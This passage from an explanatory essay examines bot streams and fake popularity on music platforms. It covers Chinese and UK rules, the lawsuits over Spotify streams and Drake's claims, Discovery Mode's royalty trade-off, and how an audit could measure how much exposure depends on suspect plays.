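China's rules address fake engagement more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 14 forbids providers from using algorithms to register false accounts or to fake likes, comments and shares. It also forbids them from manipulating trending lists or recommending something excessively to interfere with what people see. These prohibitions cover logging, ranking and serving by the company that runs the recommender, but they do not make it responsible for every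 outsider who sends bots to it.

Article 11 of the rules also requires services to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to actively present information that reflects "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and trending lists. The same staff who could stop a false hit may therefore have to promote what the government favours. Users can turn off personalised recommendations, and services able to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform, but the authorities can also order a service to suspend updates.

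The UK's approach depends on the content. Ofcom's 2025 proposal to hold back possibly illegal posts until someone has reviewed them would stop engagement from increasing their exposure before they could spread widely. But neither that proposal nor the crisis protocols that Ofcom added to its codes in June 2026 would do much about bot plays, because bot plays don't make a song illegal.

Music services can also argue that they fall outside the UK's rules for platforms, which mainly concern what users share with one another. Spotify told Ofcom that listeners could not upload and share their own audio on its main service, though it offered separate tools for podcasters.

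### Lawsuits over bot streams

A lawsuit in an American court can also force a platform to hand over documents if the case goes far enough. So far, the public has learned more from the accusations in such lawsuits than from evidence tested in court.

In November 2025 the rapper RBX (Eric Dwayne Collins) filed a proposed class action against Spotify in California. He alleges that Spotify ignored billions of false streams, including a substantial share of the roughly 37 billion streams that the rapper Drake received between January 2022 and September 2025. In one example, about 250,000 plays of a Drake song over four days in 2024 allegedly came from Turkey but appeared to come from the United Kingdom. The suit does not name Drake as a defendant or accuse him of buying the plays.

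Spotify replied that it does not benefit from artificial streaming, and said that only $60,000 of the $10 million in the Michael Smith indictment had come from Spotify. If that is right, Spotify limited Smith's income far better than its competitors did. But the Smith case does not show how well Spotify detects bots that promote a popular artist, because bot plays are much harder to pick out among a popular artist's real plays than they were on Smith's unknown songs.

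In a related case, Drake filed a petition in 2024 accusing Universal Music Group, the record company for both him and Kendrick Lamar, of using bots to promote Lamar's "Not Like Us". Universal denied it, and Spotify said it had found no evidence that bots had streamed the song millions of times. Drake withdrew the petition and sued Universal for defamation in January 2025, repeating the claim about bots. A federal judge dismissed the entire suit that October, before any trial, because the lyrics were opinion and the complaint was legally inadequate. The judge did not decide whether bots had streamed the song. Drake appealed the dismissal.

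All these disputes are about whether the plays were real. To prove harm from a feedback loop, a musician would also have to show that false plays led the recommender to favour another song, and estimate how many plays their own song lost as a result.

### Paying for promotion with lower royalties

Labels can reach more real listeners on Spotify by accepting lower royalties, without using bots. Under Discovery Mode, introduced in 2020, rights holders choose songs that they want Spotify's software to favour in radio, autoplay and some personalised mixes. In return, Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the chosen songs' plays in those places.

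A small boost can be worth the lower royalty. In the earlier loop-gain example, 1,000 seed plays brought 4,000 more. If Discovery Mode raised the exposures per play from 4 to 4.5, the same seed plays would bring 9,000 more. Even if all 9,000 earned the lower royalty, they would bring in the same amount as 6,300 ordinary plays.

But the advantage depends on other labels staying out. Suppose two labels compete for 1,000 autoplay plays, which they would normally split evenly, and a label that joins alone gets 750 of them. The table shows the first label's income, measured in full-royalty plays.

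| | Second label stays out | Second label joins |
|---|---|---|
| First label stays out | 500 | 250 |
| First label joins | 525 | 350 |

A label earns more by joining, whether or not the other label does. But if both join, each earns 350 instead of 500, neither gets extra exposure, and Spotify keeps the difference. Members of Congress Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson raised this concern with Spotify in 2021. Real labels might do better than in this example if the extra plays bring them lasting fans.

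In November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, filed a proposed class action in New York, calling Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. She alleges that Spotify misleads listeners by presenting recommendations as personal when commercial deals influence them. Spotify called the claims "nonsense" and said that Discovery Mode does not buy plays or affect editorial playlists, and that it is disclosed in the app and on Spotify's website. No court had ruled on the dispute when Spotify responded.

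The American payola statutes apply to broadcasters, so the subscriber had to rely on consumer protection law, which makes disclosure the central issue. A judge could decide that Spotify had told listeners enough without deciding whether Discovery Mode makes popularity less fair, or could order clearer labels and leave the ranking unchanged.

### What an audit would have to measure

An auditor can easily check that a platform has a policy against bots, but it is harder to find out whether the policy changes what people see. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a similar problem at TikTok. The platform uses software to prevent long runs of similar videos that are within its rules but may do harm through repetition. To support its rating of the remaining risk as "Medium", however, it cites the removal of videos that break its rules, which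 does not show whether people still see too many of the permitted ones. TikTok also reports how many people use its safety tools, but not whether the tools work.

For false popularity, an audit would need three measurements.

The auditor needs a daily record of how many times the service presented a song through search, listeners' playlists, editorial playlists, algorithmic playlists and autoplay, and how people responded in each case. The timing matters as well as the totals. If autoplay exposure rises the day after a few hundred new accounts play a song, those accounts are worth investigating, though they may be irrelevant if the rise follows an editor's decision to pick the song.

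**The audience without the suspect plays.** The auditor would retrain the model without those plays, much as TikTok could do for the Romanian election:

share of exposure that depends on suspect plays = (E − E′) / E

where E is the song's exposure with all plays included and E′ is its exposure without the suspect ones. Suppose the song gets 50,000 exposures with all plays, 40,000 without those that a strict detector flags, and 30,000 without those that a looser one flags. The honest answer is then a range from 20% to 40%. The auditor should also repeat the training several times, since Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that results for small groups varied widely between runs.

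This test works only if the platform has kept the old logs and models. The Commission ordered TikTok to retain data before it opened the Romanian case. Without such an order, a company that regularly replaces its model may be unable to reconstruct last month's recommendations.

**The effect of an intervention.** To learn whether slowing suspicious songs helps, a platform could slow a random half of them and compare their later audiences with those of the other half. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a rough rule is

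songs per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

Audience size varies widely between songs. If the standard deviation is three times the average, detecting a 50% reduction requires about 576 songs per group, and detecting a 20% reduction requires 3,600. An audit of a few famous cases could not measure the effect reliably.

The comparison can also exaggerate the effect, because songs compete for the same listeners. If every song would normally get 100 exposures, and the slowdown cuts half the songs to 60 each, the other half could pick up the lost exposures and rise to 140 each. The two groups would then differ by 80 exposures per song, although the slowdown removed only 40 from each slowed song. A better design would divide listeners into groups and train a separate recommender on each, much as Music Lab ran eight versions of its market. This would be expensive, but it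 would also capture the later rounds that retraining on old data misses.

Comparison groups can put users at risk. Martin describes a Bloomberg report that TikTok had withheld protections against repetitive harmful content from about 10% of its users to measure the protections' effect. One of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. His case is a strong reason for outside review before a platform withholds a safety measure, although it does not show that the missing protections caused his death. Randomised tests on suspicious songs are much easier to justify because the potential harm is mostly financial.

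### Secrecy, privacy and state control

Platforms have a legitimate interest in protecting their algorithms, but much of the audit can be done without publishing them. Commission officials told reporters that they had analysed about 20,000 TikTok videos and "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", though they did obtain internal documents and data that a university team could not simply demand. The DSA lets platforms remove confidential information from published audit reports if they give regulators the full version and the reasons for each removal. This seems a reasonable compromise for model code, but much less so for the share of a song's exposure that came from autoplay, since competitors could learn little from it.

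Listening records can reveal people's habits, health or religion, and removing names may not protect their privacy when a song has only a dozen listeners. An auditor could avoid copying the records by running an agreed analysis on the platform's computers and taking away only the totals. But someone must still be able to check individual accounts, because totals alone cannot show whether 900 plays came from bots or from a fan club.

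Publishing some details would help fraudsters more than the public. A promoter who knows Spotify's reported 90% threshold for artificial tracks can add 100 real plays to 900 automated ones and stay just within the limit. The Commission likewise keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Publishing results while keeping detection rules confidential would avoid most of this risk, as long as an independent auditor can see both.

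A government that can order a platform to reduce exposure may use that power against critics. China's rules illustrate the danger because they combine protection against fake engagement with a duty to promote approved values. The DSA gives officials less direct control. Even in a declared crisis, the platform chooses the specific measures, and the Commission's decision can last at most three months, extendable by up to three more. Regnier said the Romanian case aimed to protect voters' choice, not to decide who should win. But a regulator that treats one candidate's surge as suspicious and another's as genuine could influence an election without ordering the removal of any posts.

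A law that requires evidence of how a platform distributes exposure is safer than one that specifies which items should get it. A regulator could require every large music service to report how much exposure depends on suspect plays, and could penalise false reports, without deciding which songs the service recommends. The case for temporary limits, with published reasons and a quick appeal to a court, is stronger for elections, where a false surge can do lasting harm within days.
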